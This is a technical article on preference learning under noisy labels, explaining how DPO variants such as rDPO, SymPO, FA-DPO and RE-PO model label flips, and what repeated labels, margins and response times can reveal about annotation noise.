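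Errors that favour one kind of response can reverse the majority even for a single pair of responses. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) models the observed labels as a mixture, in which some follow the preference the developer wants and others follow a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If 55% of clean labels favour the shorter of two answers, but one label in five comes from a person who always picks the longer one, the shorter answer wins only 44% of the time. No flip rate can produce this figure, because flips can only move 55% to somewhere between 45% and 55%. rDPO would amplify the reversed majority as if it were a real preference. When Afzali and colleagues added 30% length-biased labels, 69% of rDPO's answers to 150 test prompts were longer than those of the starting model, compared with 57% for DPO and 55% for cDPO.

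### Losses that need no flip rate

A symmetric loss satisfies $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=K$ for some constant $K$. The logistic loss does not, because the sum grows with the size of $z$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, does, with $K=1$. Nishimori and colleagues apply such losses to the implicit margin and call the method SymPO. If a clean label has margin $m$ and a flip reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

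$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

Uniform flips scale the loss down and add a constant. Neither changes which model has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

When $\varepsilon$ varies between pairs, the added constant still doesn't affect which model is best, but each comparison is now weighted by $1-2\varepsilon$. In the two-group example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.3. The best model stays the same if every flip probability is below one half, no flip probability depends on which response the clean label favours, and a single model can reach the lowest possible expected loss on every pair at once. No set of positive weights can then make another model better.

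With the sigmoid loss, a flexible enough reward function can come arbitrarily close to meeting the last condition by ranking every pair correctly and making all the gaps large. It would put A first in the three-response example, where the Bradley–Terry fit failed. A small network that has to get some pairs wrong has no such guarantee, and uneven noise would change which pairs it gets wrong.

Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee assumes noise that doesn't depend on the content, and they leave instance-dependent noise to future work. They let the flip rate depend on whether the first or the second response deserved to win, as with an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's whatever their quality. They argue that swapping the two responses at random turns this into uniform noise at the average rate. Swapping equalises the average rates for the two positions, but pairs that GPT-4 deserved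 to win still have few flips and pairs that GPT-3 deserved to win still have many. If the annotator always picks GPT-4, every label on the pairs that GPT-3 deserved to win is wrong, and a symmetric loss can't recover the right order from them.

Symmetric losses also don't recover the size of the reward gap. For the sigmoid loss, the expected loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows in the favoured direction, whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.99. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward function that ranks responses correctly is still enough to train a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model, but this is a weaker result than finding the best policy for a given $\beta$.

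The sigmoid loss weights each comparison by $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of zero. At $m=-3$ the weight is 0.045, compared with 0.95 for DPO. This reduces the effect of wrong labels on easy pairs, but it also slows learning from a correct label when the model strongly prefers the wrong response. Liang and colleagues had already combined a sigmoid term with the logistic loss in 2024, which keeps some of DPO's larger weight on such pairs.

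Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the reward. They drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then flipped 40% of them. A network trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 69% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58% for one trained with the logistic loss. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. The sigmoid loss had a win rate 5.2 percentage points above DPO's with 40% of labels flipped, and 3.0 points above with no added flips. More than half of the advantage therefore did not come from the added flips, which had the same rate for every comparison.

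### Noise in the first steps of training

The fitted values above describe the minimum of each loss, but developers usually stop training well before that point. Im and Li (2025) study this earlier stage in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They analyze a family of losses that includes DPO, without correcting for noise. They measure how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly and ignore the size of the gap.

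In this setting, each prompt's internal representation is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the prompts form two clusters. One answer is right for every prompt in the first cluster, and the opposite answer is right for every prompt in the second. The proof tracks only the model's last layer. At the start of training, all comparisons have equal weight, so the layer moves in the direction of the sum of the representations, each given a plus or minus sign by its label. On average, flipping labels uniformly at rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies this sum by $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. With enough data, the model therefore separates the clusters almost as well as it would with clean labels.

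Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $d$ the dimension of the representations, and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly each cluster is packed. Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$, as long as the flip rate stays below one half by an amount of order $\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\log N/N}$. The number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as in the rDPO bound. Close to a flip rate of one half, the expected error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

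The theorem's conditions are very strict. The centres of the two clusters must be more than 157° apart, almost opposite each other. Another condition allows such a wide angle only when $N$ is huge, and together the two conditions require more than 26 billion comparisons. The theorem helps explain why uniform flips do little harm early in training, but it can't be used to estimate how much noise a real dataset can tolerate.

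Im and Li also analyse uncertainty noise, where labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with every reward gap divided by one noise scale, $\omega$. They convert $\omega$ into an equivalent flip rate based on the expected share of ordering errors. The same guarantee then holds with corrections of order $1/d$, which are tiny for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Ordering errors are most common near the boundary between the clusters, where the gaps are small, but they are equally common on both sides, so they don't favour either answer.

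Im and Li remark, without proof, that they expect the theorem to hold with the average rate when flip rates differ between comparisons, because their argument controls the number of flipped labels. But two datasets with the same average flip rate can lead to different answers if the flips in one are concentrated in a single cluster. Suppose two clusters have flip rates of 0.05 and 0.35, and their centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, are 60° apart. The first update then points along $0.9\mu_1-0.3\mu_2$, which gives a score of $0.9\times0.5-0.3=0.15$ at the centre of the second cluster. A positive score means the first cluster's answer, which is wrong for the second. With a uniform rate of 0.20, the score would be $-0.3$, which is right. Longer training could correct the mistake, and it wouldn't arise with clusters as far apart as the theorem requires.

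Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, a willingness to make acausal trades and a desire to remove safety precautions. In some runs they flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels at a uniform rate, and in others they used uncertainty noise of matching strength. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for the first behaviour than for the second. The distance between the average representations of the two classes was 18.3 for the first behaviour and 5.1 for the second. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this distance before training and use a noise-robust loss when it is small. The distance also depends on the model. For the second behaviour, it was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model, which was the least robust to flips, and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned one, which was the most robust. Uncertainty noise made errors more likely on some comparisons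 than on others, and accuracy followed similar trends to those under uniform flips. But Im and Li did not deliberately concentrate the errors in one class, which is the case where the average flip rate can be misleading.

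## Can the noise in each comparison be recovered from the labels?

A correction that varies between pairs needs a flip probability or a noise scale for each pair, and nobody records these when collecting labels. At best, the labels show how often people choose each response. To estimate the noise, a developer has to split that frequency into a clean preference and an error rate, and many splits fit the labels equally well.

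### Three explanations for the same 70%

Suppose enough people labelled one pair for us to know that its observed preference probability was exactly $q=0.70$. Each row of the table fits this value perfectly.

| Reward gap | Noise scale $s$ | Clean probability $p$ | Flip probability $\varepsilon$ | Observed $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
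| 1.69 | 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

There are infinitely many other solutions. With a noise scale of 1, any flip probability from 0 to 0.30 works, and the clean probability $p=(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ rises from 0.70 to 1 as the flip probability increases. A flip probability below one half can't exceed the minority's share of the labels, so a pair on which 98% of people agree has a flip probability of at most 2%. Every value up to that limit fits the labels equally well. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the same point about ordinary classification, where the clean probabilities and the noise can't both be estimated from noisy labels without a further assumption.

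Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which isn't enough to determine $q$ for that pair. A model has to estimate $q$ by pooling similar pairs, and even a perfect estimate would not separate $p$ from $\varepsilon$.

Comparing the same responses with many others rules out some kinds of noise, as with the three inconsistent win rates earlier, but it doesn't settle the matter. Take a dataset that follows the Bradley–Terry model with no flips, so that $q=\sigma(\Delta)$ for every pair. Now double every reward gap and give each pair the flip probability $\varepsilon=q(1-q)$. The clean probability becomes

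$$\sigma(2\Delta)=\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

and since $1-2\varepsilon=q^2+(1-q)^2$, the flip equation returns exactly the old $q$. Every win rate in the dataset stays the same. The flip probability in the second account is 25% at a tie, 21% at $q=0.70$ and 2% at $q=0.98$, which is just the pattern that one would expect if annotators made more mistakes on close pairs. So flips concentrated near ties can look identical to smaller rewards with no flips at all.

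Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (published in *Machine Learning* in 2018), remark that one can calculate the flip probability at each score if the curve linking scores to clean probabilities is known. For preferences, their formula becomes

$$\varepsilon(\Delta)=\frac{q-\sigma(\Delta)}{1-2\,\sigma(\Delta)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives the curve, but the formula also needs the gaps in their true units. The doubling example shows that the labels don't determine those units.

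### A noise scale that depends only on the prompt

In the model of Khorasani and colleagues, multiplying a prompt's noise scale and all its rewards by the same positive factor changes no choice probability. A plain Bradley–Terry fit can therefore account for a noise scale $s(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ by dividing all the rewards for that prompt by $s(x)$. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so the labels cannot rule out this rescaling.

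The original and rescaled rewards lead to different language models, though. Since the optimal policy changes the odds by a factor of $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, dividing the rewards by $s(x)$ has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty $\beta$ by $s(x)$ on that prompt. With $\beta=1$, the odds for the pair with a gap of 1.69 and a scale of 2 should rise by a factor of 5.4, but plain DPO fits a gap of 0.85 and raises them by a factor of 2.3. It therefore makes smaller changes on noisy prompts. A developer might want this, but can't tell from the labels whether the prompt was noisy or the responses were close in reward.

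Comparing reward levels across kinds of prompt is just as uncertain. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from comparisons ranked by preference strength, notes that such data determine rewards only up to a constant, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the training data compare responses only within each domain, they give no basis for saying that an answer in one domain is better than an answer in another.

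### What known target margins add

Many datasets also record how much better the winner was. Khorasani and colleagues turn these ratings into target margins, subtract the margin from the reward gap and then divide by the prompt's noise scale. Each comparison thus has a score

$$t=\frac{\Delta-\gamma}{s}$$

where $\gamma$ is the target margin. Without a margin, doubling $\Delta$ and $s$ together leaves $t$ unchanged. A margin fixed in reward units doesn't double with them, so it might serve as a ruler.

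One comparison isn't enough to determine the noise scale. With a margin of $\gamma=1$ and a score of $t=1.5$, the gap could be 4 with a scale of 2, or 2.5 with a scale of 1. Suppose a second comparison of the same two responses has a margin of 3 and a score of 0.5. Subtracting the scores cancels the gap and gives $1.5-0.5=(3-1)/s$, so the scale is 2 and the gap is 4.

Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when this works. Take all the comparisons on one prompt, and treat their margins and scores as known. The scores determine the scale and every compared reward gap if and only if there is no function $h$, assigning one number to each response, such that

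$$\gamma=h(\text{winner})-h(\text{loser})$$

in every comparison. If such offsets exist, one can multiply the scale by any positive number $a$ and replace the reward $r$ with $ar+(1-a)h$. The new gap is $a\Delta+(1-a)\gamma$, and subtracting $\gamma$ leaves $a(\Delta-\gamma)$, so the factor $a$ cancels and no score changes.

Margins don't always determine the scale, as an example with three responses shows. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with margins of 1, 1 and 2. Offsets of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce all three margins, so the scale remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no offsets can reproduce them, because A's margin over C would have to be 2. The reward gaps from A to B and from B to C must still add up to the gap from A to C, so $t_{AB}+t_{BC}-t_{AC}=-1/s$, which gives the scale.

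Khorasani and colleagues found that prompts in two real datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, almost never meet this condition. They checked the comparisons they trained on, after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had a single distinct pair of responses, as did 22,112 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Once records that compare a response with itself were left out, the condition held for no prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 in HelpSteer3. Adding annotators would not help by itself, because repeating a comparison with the same margin adds no contrast.

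Even for those 12 prompts, the scales can't be computed directly from the dataset. The theorem takes the scores as given, but a dataset contains a label and a rating. When the margins nearly match a set of offsets, a small error in the scores also causes a large error in the scale. Khorasani and colleagues instead fit one scale function across all prompts, and they don't claim that it recovers the annotation noise.

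### When repeated labels help

Collecting several labels per pair does not separate $p$ from $\varepsilon$ if each annotator makes a fresh judgment, drawn from $p$, and each label may then flip independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Each label favors the first response with probability $q$, regardless of the others, so more labels only give a more precise estimate of $q$. Two annotators disagree 42% of the time both when $p=0.70$ with no flips and when $p=0.90$ with a flip rate of 0.25. Because $q=0.70$ in both cases, the distribution of votes is also the same for any larger panel.

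The answer changes if each pair has one true label that all annotators are trying to report. Now $p$ is the share of similar pairs whose true label is the first response, and only flips can cause disagreement. Two annotators disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero without flips and 0.375 at a flip rate of 0.25. Two labels per pair are enough to find the flip rate if it is below one half and the labels cover a large group of pairs with the same $p$ and $\varepsilon$.

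That calculation assumes flips are equally likely in both directions. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, allow unequal rates and prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify these rates. The labels must be informative and independent given the true label, and all three must have the same error rates. Their counterexample for two labels applies to preferences as follows.

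| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True label names the first response | 70% | 80% |
| Flip rate when it does | 20% | 24.2% |
| Flip rate when it names the second | 20% | 7% |
| One label names the first response | 62% | 62% |
| Two labels both name it | 46% | 46% |
| Three labels all name it | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The settings differ only in the last row. The theorem is about the long-run frequencies of such triples, so three labels on a single pair aren't enough to determine that pair's flip rate. A developer has to pool many pairs with the same rates to tell 36.1% from 34.8%.

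The noise estimate depends mostly on whether we assume each pair has a true label. Suppose 1,000 people label one pair and split 700 to 300. If each person's judgment was a separate random draw, the reward gap may be 0.85 and there may have been no mistakes. If there is one true label and most people are right, 300 people made mistakes and the flip rate is about 30%. When the flip rate can differ for every pair, vote counts cannot rule out either interpretation.

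Assuming a single true label is reasonable when the question is which of two sums is correct. It is much less reasonable for the many pairs where, as Zhang and colleagues found, people want different things, because it treats legitimate disagreement as error. Annotators' errors can also fail to be independent. If a fluent wrong answer fools every annotator, they all agree and the estimated flip rate is zero.

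Liu and colleagues also show that labels from an example's two nearest neighbours can replace repeated labels if all three examples have the same true label and the same noise. Earlier work they cite found that, in image data, more than 99% of examples met the true-label condition with features learnt from clean labels, and roughly 80% did with weaker features. The condition is harder to meet for preferences, because two pairs of responses can answer almost the same prompt and still have different winners. The better response might come first in one pair and second in the other, or one response might contain a mistake that its neighbour lacks.

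### What a developer can learn without the flip rates

Some tasks need only $q$. The majority label stays correct when every flip probability is below one half, as the previous section explained, and Menon and colleagues prove this for binary labels in general. They also show that one half is the only threshold with this property. A clean probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ exactly when

$$q>\tau+\varepsilon(1-2\tau)$$

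To select the pairs with $p$ above 0.8, for instance, a developer would need a cut-off of $q=0.77$ where the flip rate is 0.05 and 0.59 where it is 0.35. The developer therefore needs the flip rates to find the pairs with a clear winner, but not to choose the better response in a pair.

Menon and colleagues identify one case in which $q$ also ranks examples correctly from low $p$ to high $p$. The flip rates must depend on a score that orders examples by $p$, and they must not increase as $p$ moves away from one half. The difference between the two flip rates must also meet a technical condition, which holds automatically when they are equal. Flips caused by near ties fit this description, but flips caused by length don't, because a long pair with a clear winner can have a lower $q$ than a short pair with a less clear winner.

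For noise of this kind, they use the Isotron algorithm, which alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a rising curve from the score to the label frequency. It does not separate the clean curve from the flips. In a test on handwritten sixes and sevens, they flipped 44.6% of the training labels, with more flips near the boundary between the digits. The Isotron classified 80.9% of test digits correctly, compared with 68.7% for ridge regression, a standard linear method. With 16% of labels flipped, the Isotron classified 98.6% correctly and ridge regression 98.7%.

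### Extra information, and what it assumes

Trusted labels are the most direct way to recover the size of a preference. If a clean sample shows that $p=0.90$ for some kind of pair and the ordinary labels give $q=0.70$, the flip rate is $(p-q)/(2p-1)=0.25$, assuming flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proves that weights tuned on a clean set can recover the reward gaps that DPO would learn from clean data, even when flips favour one response. In that case, $p$ and $q$ give one equation for two unknown flip rates, so the method can recover the gap without recovering those rates.

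The theorem requires that every kind of pair can enter both the clean set and the training set, and that entry doesn't depend on the clean label. Curators can easily break the second condition. Suppose 60% of clean labels favour the longer answer, but curators find the other 40% surprising and discard half of them. Then 75% of the labels left in the clean set favour the longer answer, and the weights will reproduce that 75% preference.

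Recording who made each label helps if annotators differ in reliability. A developer can then estimate each person's error rate from many pairs, assuming that the rate is stable and everyone judges by the same standard. If people differ in taste, pairwise choices may not be enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from a mixed population don't determine how preferences are distributed, so rankings of at least three responses are needed. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, just as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. Full rankings show the difference, because B is always in the middle in the first population and only a third of the time in the second.

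Ratings of strength or confidence add information to each label, but their meaning has to be consistent. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses a confidence score for each label to make instance-dependent noise tractable in classification. That score has to measure the probability that the label is correct, whereas a rating of "much better" measures strength of preference, and annotators may use it more freely on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the boundaries between rating categories can vary by prompt, differences in those boundaries can again be indistinguishable from differences in the noise scale.

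The same team tested whether strength ratings predict agreement in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others' average rating was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The ratings therefore carry information, but a strong rating could reflect either a large reward gap or little noise, and this test doesn't separate the two.

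Response times can separate the first two explanations of the 70%, a small reward gap without flips and a larger gap with them. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence drifts towards one option at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random jitter, until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. With $a=1$, the model gives

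$$p=\sigma(2\Delta),\qquad \text{mean decision time}=\frac{\tanh\Delta}{\Delta}$$

Choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the factor of 2 in the units. Decision times add information because people decide faster when the gap is large. The mean time is 0.94 in the model's units if $p=0.70$, and 0.73 if $p=0.90$. A flip after the decision, such as a misclick, changes the label but not the time. A pair with $q=0.70$ and a mean time of 0.73 would therefore suggest that some labels were flipped.

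Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, reach a more general result in economics. Noisy choices alone can't reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise, but a condition on the distribution of response times can replace those assumptions.

For language models, the difficulty is that people may spend most of the recorded time reading. In their main analysis, Sawarni and colleagues treat the barrier $a$ and the time spent on anything other than deciding as known. They acknowledge that this non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks, and they tested the method on synthetic data and images. Their loss is fairly insensitive to small errors in the non-decision time. If the barrier is unknown, the method recovers only the gap divided by $a$. If people deliberate more carefully on some prompts, the barrier varies by prompt, and this variation becomes part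 of the estimated rewards, as variation in a noise scale does.

The remaining option, which requires no new data, is to restrict what the flip probability can depend on. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar examples have similar noise. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each example into a part that determines the clean label and a part that contributes to the noise, and proves that the noise can be recovered if one can find the second part.

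Even a correct restriction may not be enough for preferences. Suppose flips depend only on length, and a developer somehow knows that a group of short pairs and a group of long pairs have the same $p$. If the observed probabilities are 0.77 and 0.59, the clean probability could be 0.80 with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.35, or 0.95 with flip rates of 0.20 and 0.40. The restriction fixes the ratio of the two groups' signals at three to one, but not the level of noise. Pairs with a certain winner would fix the level, because they have $p=1$ and their share of wrong labels equals the flip rate. Liu and colleagues call such examples anchor points.

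The restriction also fails if labellers actually prefer longer answers, because length then affects both the preference and the noise. Xu and colleagues let the flip probability depend on length, on how predictable the text is to the model, and on the model's reward margin. The margin also determines $p$, so a flip rate that falls as the margin grows can look like a change in the size of the rewards, much as in the doubling example. One could then tell them apart only by the exact shapes of the two curves. Xu and colleagues' consistency guarantee therefore assumes an accurate estimate of the flip model.

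## How do methods that estimate a flip probability for each pair work?

A developer with no trusted labels, repeated labels or response times can still use the language model itself as evidence of label errors. If a partly trained model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, the label may be wrong. FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all use this evidence, but they correct for errors in different ways.

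### The FA-DPO loss

Xu and colleagues presented FA-DPO, short for flipping-aware DPO, at the AAAI conference in 2026. Write $p=\sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label before any flip. By the flip equation, the label's probability after a possible flip is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, and FA-DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this number:

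$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}}=-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the DPO loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down the same likelihood with a single known flip rate, but rejected it as biased because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on the clean label. With enough labels for a pair and the correct $\varepsilon$, however, minimizing it recovers the clean probability, as rDPO does.

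FA-DPO bounds the loss on a single label both above and below, whereas the rDPO loss has no lower limit. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the FA-DPO loss always lies between $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and $-\log\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ those limits are 0.22 and 1.61, so the loss never exceeds 1.61, however low a probability the model gives the label. The DPO loss on such a label can grow without limit.

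### Four gradient weights for the same label

The gradient weight shows how hard a comparison pushes the model towards its label. For FA-DPO it is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

which is the DPO weight, $1-p$, multiplied by a fraction. Suppose the model gives a label only a 10% chance and the flip probability is 0.2. The weight is then 0.90 for DPO, 0.70 for cDPO, 1.23 for rDPO and 0.21 for FA-DPO. The table adds three other values of $p$, still with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

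| Method | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| FA-DPO | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The first three methods give the most weight to the labels that the model finds least believable, whereas FA-DPO gives them little weight. The label with $p=0.1$ could have arisen in two ways. Either the labeller chose the response that the label marks as preferred and the label was not flipped, which has probability $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, or the labeller chose the other response and the label was flipped, which has probability $0.2\times0.9=0.18$. The chance that the label is unflipped is therefore $0.08/0.26$, or 0.31. Subtracting $p$ gives FA-DPO's weight, 0.21, and the same subtraction works for any $p$ and $\varepsilon$.

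The weight rises with the model's confidence in the label only up to a point. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ it peaks at one third, when $p$ is also one third, and then falls as the model learns the label. Xu and colleagues describe the weight as rising with confidence, but that is true only of the fraction. FA-DPO therefore learns most from labels to which the model gives a probability somewhat below one half. The drawback is that a correct label gets the same tiny weight as a flipped one if the model is badly wrong about the pair.

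### Predicting the flip probability

So far $\varepsilon$ has been a given number. FA-DPO predicts it for each pair with a logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon=\sigma\big(\omega_0+\omega\cdot h\big)$$

Here $h$ is a list of six features of the pair, and $\omega_0$ and $\omega$ together contain seven learned parameters. Two features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in their lengths. Two more, which Xu and colleagues call perplexity features, are the average of the log-probabilities that the model gives the two responses and the absolute difference between those log-probabilities. The last two are the average implicit reward and the absolute implicit margin.

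As printed, the perplexity features use each response's total log-probability instead of an average per word. Longer responses almost always have lower totals, so these features partly measure length again.

None of the six features depends on which response won, so reversing a label leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. Two pairs with the same features always have the same $\varepsilon$, even if the model's prediction matches one label but not the other. $\varepsilon$ therefore estimates how likely labeling errors are for pairs with given features. Estimating how likely an individual label is to be wrong requires combining $\varepsilon$ with $p$, as in the calculation that gave 0.31.

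To learn $\omega$, Xu and colleagues minimise the same loss while holding the language model fixed. Labels that differ from the model's prediction raise the predicted flip probability for pairs with similar features, and matching labels lower it. Suppose that, in a large group of pairs with the same features, the model gives one response in each pair a 90% chance of being preferred, but the labels pick that response only 74% of the time. The best flip probability for the group is then $(0.90-0.74)/0.80=0.2$. A developer with trusted labels would make the same calculation, but with a figure from those labels in place of the model's 90%.

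Using a single $\varepsilon$ per pair also keeps the flip equation's assumption that flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* relaxes this assumption by using two flip rates, one for when the clean label favours the first response and one for when it favours the second.

### Flip probabilities of one half and above

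When $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the label's probability is one half whatever the model predicts, so the comparison gets zero weight and has no effect on the language model. FA-DPO drops these pairs because of their flip probability, although Xu and colleagues describe this as filtering out ambiguous, low-margin pairs. A close pair has $p$ near one half but can have any flip probability. FA-DPO would also drop a pair with an obvious winner if it predicted $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ from the pair's features.

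When $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, the weight becomes negative and training favours the response that the label rejected. A label with $\varepsilon=0.8$ has the same effect as the opposite label with $\varepsilon=0.2$. If $\varepsilon=0.8$ and the model gives the recorded label a 90% chance, the weight is −0.21, so training lowers that chance. The features do not depend on the label, so if $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half for one type of pair, such as those with very long responses, FA-DPO reverses every label on those pairs, including the correct ones.

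The data alone can't show that such a reversal is wrong. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so a model that ranks everything backwards and treats most labels as flipped fits equally well. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out the same symmetry in their method, RW-DPO. They start from an ordinary DPO fit so that training begins with most labels treated as correct.

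### Warm-up and alternating updates

FA-DPO also starts with a warm-up, which Xu and colleagues describe in two ways. In their text, they first train the flip model, using what the language model has learnt early in training. In their algorithm, they begin with an ordinary DPO update of the language model. The two descriptions are consistent if DPO comes first and flip-model training second. Some DPO training has to come first because the language model starts out identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every $p$ is one half. Changing $\varepsilon$ then has no effect on the loss, so the flip model gets no training signal.

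After the warm-up, training alternates between the flip model and the language model, with one held fixed while the other trains for a set number of batches. Xu and colleagues tried turns of 20 and 50 batches. The method needed little extra computation because they made only one pass through the data and most of the features came from probabilities that DPO already computes.

The reason given for the warm-up is that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, the model's disagreement with a label is therefore useful evidence that the label is wrong, whereas later the model may agree with a wrong label because it has memorised it.

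### What the two theorems assume

Xu and colleagues prove one theorem about each half of the procedure. In the first, they show that minimising the FA-DPO loss on flipped data gives the same language model as minimising the DPO loss on clean data, provided that $\varepsilon$ is correct for every pair and never equals one half. The proof lets the margins vary freely, so the model must also be flexible enough to produce the best margins. The result applies to the full distribution of labels, not to a finite sample.

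The second theorem is that gradient descent on $\omega$ converges quickly to the true flip model. It assumes that the language model predicts the correct clean probability for every pair and that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The proof also requires $p$ to stay away from one half, since near ties carry almost no information about flips, and $\omega$ to start close enough to its true value.

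Each theorem thus assumes what the other is meant to establish. In the earlier example, labels favor one response 70% of the time. If the language model's current estimate is $p=0.70$, the best flip probability is 0, and with that flip probability the best $p$ is still 0.70. If the estimate is $p=0.90$, the best flip probability is 0.25, and the best $p$ is still 0.90. The alternating updates would stop at either answer, though at most one is right. The logistic form of $\varepsilon$ may exclude some wrong answers, but neither theorem shows that it excludes all of them.

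Another problem with real datasets that have one label per pair is that a language model flexible enough to memorise the data can minimise the joint loss by fitting every label, including the wrong ones, and driving every estimated flip probability towards zero. This is possible because the FA-DPO loss is never negative and approaches zero when $p$ approaches 1 for every recorded label and $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. FA-DPO can avoid this only if training stops before the model has fitted every label, or if the model can't memorise them all. Its success therefore depends on the course of training, which the theorems don't cover.

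### RE-PO and the reliability of annotators

*RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) uses the same likelihood but writes $1-\varepsilon$ as $\eta$, the annotator's reliability. It fits the model with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables, where the hidden variable is whether each label matches the clean preference. *RE-PO* traces the approach to Dawid and Skene, who used EM in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates, and to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that combined annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model.

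The expectation step computes the posterior probability that a label is right, given what the model currently predicts:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $\eta=0.8$, this is the 0.31 from the earlier calculation. The formula is simpler in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=m+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The log-odds of the posterior are the implicit margin plus a constant that depends on the annotator. In one example, the prompt asked for only a topic number. Both responses gave the right number, but the labelled winner also invented and answered a string of further questions, while the loser added only a sentence of explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was right. If $\eta$ was still near its starting value of 0.9, the margin must have been about −5.5, so the model's probability for the label was about 0.4%.

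The maximisation step then updates two things. The language model trains on both possible labels at once, with the loss

$$-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$$

where $w$ stays fixed during the step. And each annotator's reliability becomes the average of $w$ over all the labels that person supplied. In practice, RE-PO does this batch by batch, moving $\eta$ a tenth of the way towards the average in the current batch.

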